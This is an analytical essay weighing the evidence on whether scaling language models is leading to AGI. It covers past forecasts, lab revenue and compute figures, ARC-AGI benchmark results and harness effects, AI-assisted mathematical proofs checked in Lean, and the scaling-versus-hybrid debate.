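Bill Gates made a similar mistake. By his account, in mid-2022 he challenged OpenAI to build a system that could pass an advanced school biology exam without special training, and he thought it would take two or three years. That September he watched an early GPT-4 answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly. Microsoft's executives also saw the model, so they had evidence the public lacked when the company agreed in January 2023 to invest a reported $10 billion more in OpenAI.

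In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, publicly bet a reader that within three years an image generator would get every detail right in at least three of five difficult scenes, given ten attempts at each. He claimed victory that September, had to withdraw the claim, and won in 2025 with the generator built into OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Amodei's record of predictions is mixed. In August 2023 he told Patel that within two or three years, a model might seem like a generally well-educated person even after an hour's conversation. That was loosely worded but about right. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. By October he maintained that this was true at Anthropic and some of its customers. Across the software industry, AI's share was rising, but more slowly than he had predicted. Even Alphabet, a leading AI developer, put its own share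 at about half in early 2026.

The sceptics' record is also mixed. In January 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. Within about a year, text-trained models were answering that kind of question correctly. Marcus did better with his predictions for 2024, which included price wars, little lasting advantage for any company, modest profits and no robust solution to models making things up. His prediction that there would be no massive advance is harder to judge, because OpenAI did not release GPT-5 that year but did release o1 and announce the first results from o3.

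| Forecast | Made in | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4's loss | 2022 | End of training | Right |
| LeCun: text-trained models will never learn that the object moves | January 2022 | None | Wrong |
| Gates: two or three years to pass the biology exam | Mid-2022 | 2024–25 | Wrong, it took months |
| Alexander: three of five difficult images | June 2022 | June 2025 | Right |
| Amodei: an hour's educated conversation | August 2023 | 2025–26 | Roughly right |
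| Marcus: modest progress and profits in 2024 | March 2024 | End of 2024 | Mostly right |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Wrong for the industry |

These are well-known forecasts, not a random sample, so counting the correct ones would prove little. LeCun and Gates underestimated what larger models would do, while Amodei was too optimistic about how quickly the economy would use them. Marcus did best on business and reliability. An executive who knew this record would have had good reason to expect better models, but less reason to trust a timetable from a lab's chief executive.

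Two more ambitious forecasts are still open. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government it expected systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has bet Marcus that AI will manage eight of ten hard tasks, including writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, by the end of 2027. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses and Marcus will give $2,000 if he does, so the odds were fair to Brundage only if he was more than 90% sure of winning.

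### Customers, revenue and costs

By September 2026 OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, up from 100 million in 2023. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October. Most of these people pay nothing, so this is evidence that the products are useful, or at least habit-forming, but not that they are profitable.

In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published figures that seem to show revenue rising in step with computation.

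| End of year | Computing capacity, gigawatts | Annual rate of revenue, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | more than 20 |

Each gigawatt brought in about $10 billion a year throughout, with no sign of diminishing returns. But OpenAI needs computers to answer customers' questions, so its revenue would rise with capacity even if the models had stopped improving, provided there was enough demand. The figures show that OpenAI could sell what it built, but not how much its research computing contributed.

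Anthropic's revenue grew even faster, reaching an annual rate of more than $44 billion, according to SemiAnalysis. But the labs must pay to develop new models as well as to serve customers. The Information reported that OpenAI took in $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and spent $6.7 billion on research and development. A skeptic could accept all of these revenue figures and still doubt that the business will ever be profitable, because research spending may keep rising.

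OpenAI's commitments also far exceeded its sales. In November 2025 Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, some 70 times the company's annualised revenue. Strong sales growth was a good reason to build more data centres. But to justify commitments that large, OpenAI had to expect the growth to continue for years, and in late 2025 it had only about three years of sales on which to base that expectation.

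Revenue is weak evidence of progress towards AGI. It bears most directly on the definition in OpenAI's charter, because customers are paying for work they consider valuable. Workers worldwide earn very roughly $60 trillion a year, and the two companies' revenue, on the figures above, is about 0.1% of that. This share understates how much work the models do, since the companies charge far less for it than a person would. Still, a company could earn several times as much from assistants that never come close to replacing their users.

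### What the labs say is driving progress

The labs' more recent accounts describe how they do their research. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents had completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year.

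If those estimates are sound, they give OpenAI's executives a good reason to keep investing. But researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so the success rate could change even if the agents don't improve. It could rise as researchers learn which tasks suit agents, or fall as they try more ambitious ones. OpenAI also produced the estimates itself and benefits when investors believe them, although a company seeking only to promote itself would be unlikely to publish the low score for serving code.

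Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that the lab saw no significant acceleration in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen steadily, and DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its model Gemini 4 Argon to more computation and organisational investment.

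DeepMind's explanation is close to what scaling advocates would predict, and the lab passed up a more exciting claim about AI improving itself. But Alphabet has an interest in crediting computation, since it is spending about $200 billion this year, largely on computing capacity. Computation and staff effort also increased together, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the gain. The explanation has already shifted, too. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

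Outsiders can check that released models have improved, but they largely have to rely on the labs to explain why. To separate the effect of more computation from that of better methods, a researcher would need to train comparable models with different computing budgets, and only a few companies can afford to do that at the largest scale.

### Whether scaling can be shown to have failed

Advocates treated the labs' turn to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as further success for scaling. A critic can fairly object that if every new method becomes another kind of scaling, no result could count against the claim that scaling works.

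Scientists often revise a theory to save it. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos considered this reasonable if the revised theory successfully predicts something new, but not if it only explains away failures. The move to reasoning models does well by this standard. OpenAI's results for o1 implied that more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning would bring further gains, and those gains appeared in o3 within months.

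However, OpenAI needed a new training method as well as more computers to build o1, so its success is no evidence that the old method would have been enough. An advocate who credits scaling with every such invention is claiming that well-funded researchers will keep finding things to scale. This may be true, but no scaling law predicts it. Alexander concedes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) that researchers keep finding ways past shortages of data and that nobody knows how long they can continue.

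Sceptics can also shield their view from contrary evidence. In 2022 Alexander pointed out in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that most of the flaws Marcus had listed in earlier models had quickly disappeared in newer ones. Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer to a given question had probably gone up, but saw "no reason whatsoever" to think that the underlying problem would go away. In his reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he answered the title's question with "Probably so". His position is coherent, because a model can give right answers for bad reasons. But if fixing flaws never counts as evidence about the underlying problem, no performance test could refute his position.

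Each side could commit in advance to changing its position if specified results occurred. A lab might announce before a large training run that it would move half its research budget to other approaches if tenfold more reinforcement learning failed to improve results on new, open-ended tasks. The leading labs have published conditions under which a model would be too dangerous to release, but they have not said what disappointing results would make them leave the LLM route.

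### If AGI needs a new paradigm

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander argues that even if LLMs don't become AGI and a new paradigm is needed, that would not put AGI in the distant future. A new paradigm here means a discovery as important as the transformer or even deep learning.

His estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something of unknown duration will on average last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He dates LLMs to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010, so in 2026 the law suggests another nine years until a discovery like LLMs and sixteen until one like deep learning. He puts the chance of a discovery like LLMs at 25% within three years, and the chance of one like deep learning at 25% within five. These figures assume that today is a random moment between two discoveries, which gives a one-in-four chance that it falls in the last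 quarter of the gap. In that case, the remaining wait is at most a third of the time already passed, which is three years for LLMs and just over five for deep learning.

The rule is meant for people who know almost nothing else about the process. Alexander thinks it is too pessimistic here, because there are more AI researchers than ever and AI is starting to help them. But his estimate covers any discovery of the right size, and AGI may need a particular one. If half of such discoveries would supply what LLMs lack, the chance that the next one arrives within three years and is the right one falls to about one in eight.

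Alexander's second argument bears more directly on why labs persist. He says that when an old paradigm stopped turning computation into results efficiently, a new one let scaling continue. LLMs still turn computation into results efficiently, and while they do, labs "won't risk pursuing" replacements. If progress stalled, he expects that labs would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals and then resume scaling. The data centres would already be built, so the new method would not need the five years that separated the transformer from ChatGPT.

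On this account, the labs concentrate on LLMs because LLMs have produced good results, and they would change course if the results changed. The release of o1 is some evidence for this. One participant in the online debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* took it as a sign that labs were not too locked in to innovate when existing methods hit diminishing returns. But o1 was still a language model, so it is weaker evidence that labs could move away from LLMs.

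The best reply draws on the researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Astral Codex Ten's readers cited. Byrnes distinguishes systems that learn by imitation from those that keep learning throughout their lifetimes, and he doubts that any amount of further training could turn the first kind into the second. If he is right, a lab whose LLMs stalled would have to start again with a different design, and its experience with text prediction might not help much. The confusion could then last years instead of a few months.

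Other readers answered that today's models stop learning because developers freeze their parameters before release, and that this is partly a business decision. A lab that releases a new model every few months has little reason to let the old one keep learning, especially if every customer would then need a separate copy. On that view, labs would find continual learning more attractive if scaling slowed. But even if labs have commercial reasons not to build continual learning, that doesn't show that anyone knows how to build it.

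Alexander's figure of a few months also depends on somebody having kept working on the alternatives, as a few researchers did with neural networks before 2012. If the labs don't take alternatives seriously until LLMs stall, they will be relying on work that others had to fund.

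## Whether systems built on language models are approaching AGI

In a March 2025 survey, 76% of AI researchers doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The survey drew 475 responses, about two thirds of them from people at universities. People chose whether to take part, so they may not represent the field. It is also unclear whether "current AI approaches" includes a language model trained with reinforcement learning that uses a proof checker.

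Such doubts mostly come from four objections. Critics say LLMs need far too many examples, stop learning after release, don't understand the physical world, and can't reason reliably about unfamiliar problems. Results since the survey have weakened some of these objections much more than others.

### Learning from few examples

François Chollet objects that language models learn inefficiently. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while the small Llama 3 model was trained on roughly 11 trillion, more than 100,000 times as many. A system with that much practice may only be recalling variations on what it has seen, so Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that should be new to it. In the second version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

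The best entry in the 2025 ARC Prize competition solved 24% of the hidden puzzles, according to the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The organisers thought that AI systems could still reason well only where their training had covered the relevant knowledge. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen's entry solved 91.25% and three other teams also passed 85%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

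Contestants had to run their systems offline on modest hardware, so they could not use GPT or Claude. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an entry that scored 87% on the public leaderboard using an open language model from the Qwen family. Several copies of the model write small candidate programs for turning the example input grids into their output grids, and test them by running them. Another agent then inspects the solutions and revises the answers.

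ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. On each turn the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. The player has to find out by experiment what the objects are, how they behave and how to win. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number taken by people new to the game. A system gets 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

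| ARC-AGI-3 score | Date | Standard software | Provider's own software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

In July, the blog The Algorithmic Bridge called GPT-5.6's score of 7.8% "scandalous" in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

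The two columns differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness even at the lowest reasoning setting.

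That headline overstates the harness's contribution. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the same two changes had already tripled the score of the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones, so tripling would have brought it to 40% at most. Most of the rise to 99.9% must therefore have come from the newer model. Other harnesses did more for older models, though. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by building a more elaborate agent system around it.

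The standard harness gives the fairer comparison between companies. The provider's harness is closer to the way people play, because people remember their thoughts between moves. The higher scores are the relevant ones for judging whether systems built on LLMs can master an unfamiliar game quickly.

These scores answer Chollet's objection only if it concerns how many tries a trained system needs at a new task. His definition of intelligence also counts the trillions of words the system trained on as practice, and the scores don't answer that version of the objection. They also don't show that the skill extends far beyond games of this type, because developers could train on thousands of imitations once ARC Prize had published some of the games. ARC Prize is preparing a fourth version, due in early 2027, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

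### Learning after release

An LLM starts each assignment with the same abilities it had when it was released, whereas a person keeps getting better at a job for years. Richard Sutton and Steven Byrnes both regard this as a basic defect of LLMs.

Developers have used written notes as a partial substitute for updating a model's parameters. Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-3 doesn't change its parameters during a game, but it keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and the scripts it can reuse. When the model's working memory fills up, the agent continues from these files. The system scored 76% on the public leaderboard in a nine-hour run. Faisal reports that the winning paper in the 2026 competition went further by letting a model use code to search a complete record of everything it had seen and done.

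Notes have some advantages over memory. A company can copy them to a thousand agents at once, and staff can read and correct them. But they preserve only what the agent put into words, and an experienced engineer who spots a flaw in a design at a glance has usually absorbed hundreds of cases without writing them down. The amount a model can consider at once is also limited. If it can hold a million tokens and a day's work produces 200,000, it must start condensing or discarding material after five days, and after a working year it has produced 50 times what it can hold. It can look up a fact from March, but only if it realises that the fact matters.

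Labs can also release a retrained model every few months that corrects the last one's mistakes. Retraining improves the product for everyone, but it does not teach an individual agent the habits of the office it works in. Playing games for nine hours is also a much easier test than working somewhere for a year. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that frozen parameters do not prevent learning over hours, but the objection is still a serious one for learning over months.

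### The physical world

Yann LeCun's main complaint is that text leaves out most of what people know. He has often calculated that a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours, has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes alone, since the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second. A large LLM is trained on about the same amount of data in the form of text, which would take one person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

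LeCun thinks AI should learn from this kind of data to predict what will happen next, particularly what will happen if it acts. It shouldn't try to predict every detail. Anyone can predict that a dropped cup will break, but nobody can say where each fragment will land. His proposed world models therefore predict a simplified description of the scene instead of the next image.

He repeated the argument at a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to the South Korean news site iNews24, he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He said robots need an entirely new kind of system that predicts the next action, so that they can do things nobody trained them to do.

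Astra's results count against the strongest version of this view. ARC Prize found that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules, devised a shorthand for tracking the current state, and used both to plan. It had therefore learned to predict the effects of its own actions in a world it had never read about, which is most of what LeCun requires of a world model. But an ARC-AGI-3 game has 4,096 cells and 16 colours, and the player can think for as long as necessary between moves. In a kitchen, objects can be soft, slippery or hidden behind one another, and some events, such as a cup falling, leave little time to plan.

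Robots give a more direct test, and many of the best-known robot systems are also built on language models. In 2023 Google DeepMind took a network trained on text and images from the web and trained it further to output arm movements as if they were words. The result, RT-2, succeeded at 62% of tasks in situations its robot training had not covered, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which lacked the web training. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence used a similar design, π0.5, to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes the robot had never entered. A later version improved by practising, more than doubling its speed on some of the hardest tasks.

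So reading about the world does help a robot act in it, contrary to what LeCun's remark about the table and the object suggests. His own approach has also done well, with V-JEPA 2's robot arm. The published figures can't be used to rank the two approaches, because the robots, tasks and rooms were all different. The results also date from 2025 or earlier, which makes them old for this field. But the robots fall far short of a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. No robot result has changed the argument as the ARC-AGI-3 scores and the mathematical proofs have, so LeCun's objection has weakened the least of the four.

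### The proofs of 2026

Gary Marcus repeated in late 2025, in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, that more data would not fix LLMs' trouble with reasoning, unusual cases and generalisation. The mathematical results of the following autumn are the hardest evidence for him to explain.

The most famous is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. A simple formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and it is off by only about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error in counting primes up to any number is never much larger than that number's square root, which for a trillion is a million.

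Mathematicians study this through a function whose zeros determine the error. The hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter lie on one line, and for more than a century nobody could rule out zeros almost half a unit away. In the autumn of 2026, AI proved that these zeros are at most three eighths of a unit from the line, as Aaronson (2026) mentions in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, that they are all on the line.

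The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof and announced the next day that it was valid.

In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge described how he and Claude divided the work. He had the idea of combining two techniques that worked together in a much simpler setting, one of them new and surprising in itself, and he found the corresponding situation in the real problem. From then on, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, when they had to decide how long to make a certain chain of constructions, Claude suggested the square root of the length of the sum they were studying, a choice Alpöge thought would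 astonish other mathematicians. The letter's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. A very good mathematician therefore chose the direction, and the AI did much of the rest in about six weeks.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of 8 September had a different division of labour. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can ever develop infinite speeds. OpenAI's proof shows that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century of continuous work for a single agent, so a human team could have directed only a tiny part of it as it happened.

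But the agents may have received guidance before they started. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem with Alpöge. He says OpenAI adopted their method after hearing about their unpublished work, which would mean the agents started with their most valuable hint. OpenAI denies having seen the work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, with no outside force, and they also relied heavily on AI.

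On 4 December OpenAI published six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that if a smooth four-dimensional space can be deformed continuously into a sphere, it can also be deformed smoothly into one. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing "exotic" spheres that can be deformed continuously, but not smoothly, into an ordinary sphere, as GeekRadar explains in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Lean has checked the main result. OpenAI credits the model, which suggests that people did less than Alpöge did for the Riemann proof. But the credit doesn't show who suggested what, and a company selling AI has a reason to credit its model generously.

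These results also surprised people who know the subject. Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people with excellent forecasting records whether another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and they gave it a 10% chance. A proof is a much narrower matter than AGI, so this was not a repeat of the 2025 survey, but it does suggest that expert doubts about AI soon go out of date.

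### Marcus's reply

Two days after the Riemann announcement, Marcus responded in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). He called the result amazing but argued that it did not mean AGI had arrived. If AGI had arrived, he wrote, Claude would not have needed a human mathematician to guide the work.

He is right about who guided the proof, although he says the work took months and Alpöge's timeline covers six weeks. But his argument sets a very high standard for AGI. Hendrycks's definition asks for the abilities of a well-educated adult, and hardly any well-educated adult could have followed Alpöge's guidance, let alone produced the proof without it. Claude's need for help with the Riemann hypothesis shows that it does not surpass the best mathematicians at everything, but does not show that it falls short of people in general.

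Other results also make Alpöge's role look less essential to AI mathematics. Besides the Navier–Stokes and Poincaré results, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, according to Williams. If each had taken six weeks of an expert's time, the total would have been more than 80 years. Most of those problems were presumably much easier than Riemann's, but they must also have needed much less expert help.

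Marcus also belittled the proof itself, writing that it was 250,000 pages long and, as far as he had heard, contained no new techniques. The page count came from Alpöge, who admitted the next day that it was a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real figure was about 60,000. By 25 November the proof had a version in 76,000 lines of Lean, less than half a percent of the original length, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks. Alpöge does describe new ideas in his letter, and he credits some of them to Claude. Mathematicians will need time to judge how important these ideas are, and Marcus is right that nobody yet understands the proof well enough to draw general lessons from it.

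He compared the moment to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, an impressive use of brute force that led to little else. Deep Blue could only play chess, because IBM had designed its chips and software for the game. Claude is a general product that also writes software and drafts letters. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team thinks the Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs drew on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, including exploration, planning and memory. The comparison with Deep Blue works better as a warning about economic effects, since a proof about prime numbers won't by itself help anyone negotiate a contract. Marcus notes that Anthropic's share price hardly moved.

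### Why a proof checker matters so much

Marcus had expected gains in mathematics to carry over poorly to other work. His best argument is that medicine and business have nothing like Lean and its library, mathlib. Mathematicians can use Lean to check with certainty whether a proof is valid, and mathlib contains more than two million lines of mathematics that people have already written in checkable form.

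Whether an unreliable model is useful can depend on whether its answers can be checked. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 1% of its attempts. If it tries 459 times, it has a 99% chance of producing at least one correct answer, which a perfect checker will identify. Without a checker, someone would have 459 answers, of which about four or five are right, and no way to tell which.

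Mathematics offers some evidence that this matters in practice. Aaronson observed in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed a retraction, while several without one had. LLMs evidently still make mistakes in mathematics that Lean catches, which supports Marcus's view that the models are not reliable by themselves.

A checker can only select from what a model produces. Random typing would not produce a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis in any feasible number of attempts. Long proofs become possible when the model can break them into steps and has a reasonable chance of getting each one right, and finding those steps is what people usually mean by mathematical reasoning. The general objection that LLMs can't reason is no longer tenable, but critics can still argue that they reason well only when they get quick feedback on whether they are right.

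LeCun, who regards LLMs as a dead end, made a similar concession in Seoul when he excepted mathematics and software. These are large exceptions, because software runs much of the economy and AI research consists largely of writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, said after the Riemann proof that the methods should carry over to anything one can definitely test. That would include making AI better at building AI. If so, LLMs' abilities in mathematics and software could eventually be used to overcome the limitations LeCun sees in other areas.

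But testing is often slow or contested. A drug trial takes years, and it may never be clear whether a merger was wise. Williams raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. OpenAI's own figures for its research agents suggest that performance can be uneven even where tests exist.

Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage is a broader check because it covers ten tasks, chosen in 2024. Marcus wrote in September that he knew of no AI that had managed any of them. Two now look much closer. One is learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours. The ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest this may be within reach, although commercial games are far more complicated. The other is converting proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Claude did this on a very large scale for the Riemann hypothesis, though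 for arguments it had helped to devise. Other tasks on the list, such as writing a prize-worthy book or screenplay, can be judged only by readers and audiences. If AI completes the tasks that can be checked in other ways within a year, but none of these, Marcus will have identified the boundary correctly.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

Some executives say that AGI is already here. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, called it the beginning of the AGI era and added, "I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Both companies benefit if people believe that AGI has arrived.

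ARC Prize made no such claim about Astra, although the most striking figure came from its test. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has met that standard for one family of games. But the definition covers every human skill, and robots do not seem close to learning to plumb a bathroom as quickly as an apprentice does.

An agent that proves famous theorems still doesn't meet the standard in OpenAI's charter if people do most paid work better. Hendrycks's definition would be easier to satisfy, since it requires neither a body nor genius. By that definition, the largest gap in 2025 was long-term memory, and systems have since filled part of it by keeping notes. So LLM-based systems have moved closer to AGI by all three definitions, and further by Hendrycks's than by the charter's. This doesn't mean they will reach AGI, because more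 of the same training may not close the remaining gaps.

### Scaling or a hybrid?

Both sides cite the results of 2026 as support for their view. Marcus, who has campaigned for neurosymbolic AI for years, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that he found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product makes and uses symbolic world models. He could say the same of the Riemann proof, since Lean is a symbolic system that people designed by hand. Advocates of scaling interpret the same results as showing that a language model became good enough to use such tools.

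The word "hybrid" covers several arrangements. With Lean, a conventional program outside the language model checks its work. The software that Zeng and colleagues built for ARC-AGI-3 relies more heavily on symbols. It makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test that program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan moves. By their own measurements, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95%, although their method reran the weaker games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. A designer's idea about how to think made a large difference here, as Marcus would expect.

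Astra then reached 99.9% on a different set of games without that machinery. OpenAI's harness preserved and condensed the model's reasoning but did not require the model to write programs. The rules and shorthand that ARC Prize admired were just part of the text Astra produced. This looks like another instance of Sutton's bitter lesson, because a more general system no longer needed the hand-built method. But OpenAI has not explained how it trained Astra, as Marcus complained at the time. If engineers deliberately taught the model to build symbolic models, he could fairly claim some of the credit.

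Experiments with symbolic AI alone also give him limited support. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) present AlexNot, which uses no neural network. It solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. When they combined it with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition with 24%, the pair scored 32%, an improvement Marcus and Chollet would both predict. Yet Chen's 91% and Frieder's 87% were much higher, and in Frieder's system an LLM writes the programs.

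Who was right about the technical claim therefore depends on what one thinks it was a claim about.

| What "scaling LLMs" includes | What happened | Who looks right so far |
|---|---|---|
| Only larger pretraining runs | Labs added reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools to get these results | Marcus |
| Also reinforcement learning and long reasoning, but no symbolic tools | Astra mastered unfamiliar games, while the great proofs relied on Lean | Each side in part |
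| Any system with an LLM at its centre | Such systems proved famous theorems and mastered ARC-AGI-3 | The labs |

The narrow reading in the top row is what Marcus has usually meant by "pure scaling", and he deserves credit for doubting it when "scale is all you need" was a popular slogan. That criticism no longer applies to the leading labs, since none of them relies on pretraining alone in 2026. The broad reading describes what they build, but a lab could keep adding parts until the language model was only a small component and still call the result an LLM system.

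A fair way to identify the core of a system is to ask which part its developer could least do without. In the Riemann project, Lean would have had nothing to check without Claude, whereas Alpöge and Claude might still have found the argument without Lean, though they would have had great trouble convincing anyone that it was correct. By that test, the language model is the core of the system and the symbolic part is an indispensable aid. The answer would be different for a system in which a symbolic search made most of the discoveries and the LLM only translated the results into English.

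If today's systems are the hybrids that Marcus asked for, then the labs changed their approach when something better came along, and he can't also accuse them of repeating the same experiment. If the systems are still LLMs, the accusation may stand, but the experiment has produced results its critics did not expect. A critic could reply that the labs adopted hybrids late, after wasting money on pretraining that a hybrid would not have needed. That is possible, but the Navier–Stokes proof took 10,000 agents running at once, which is hard to do without many data centres.
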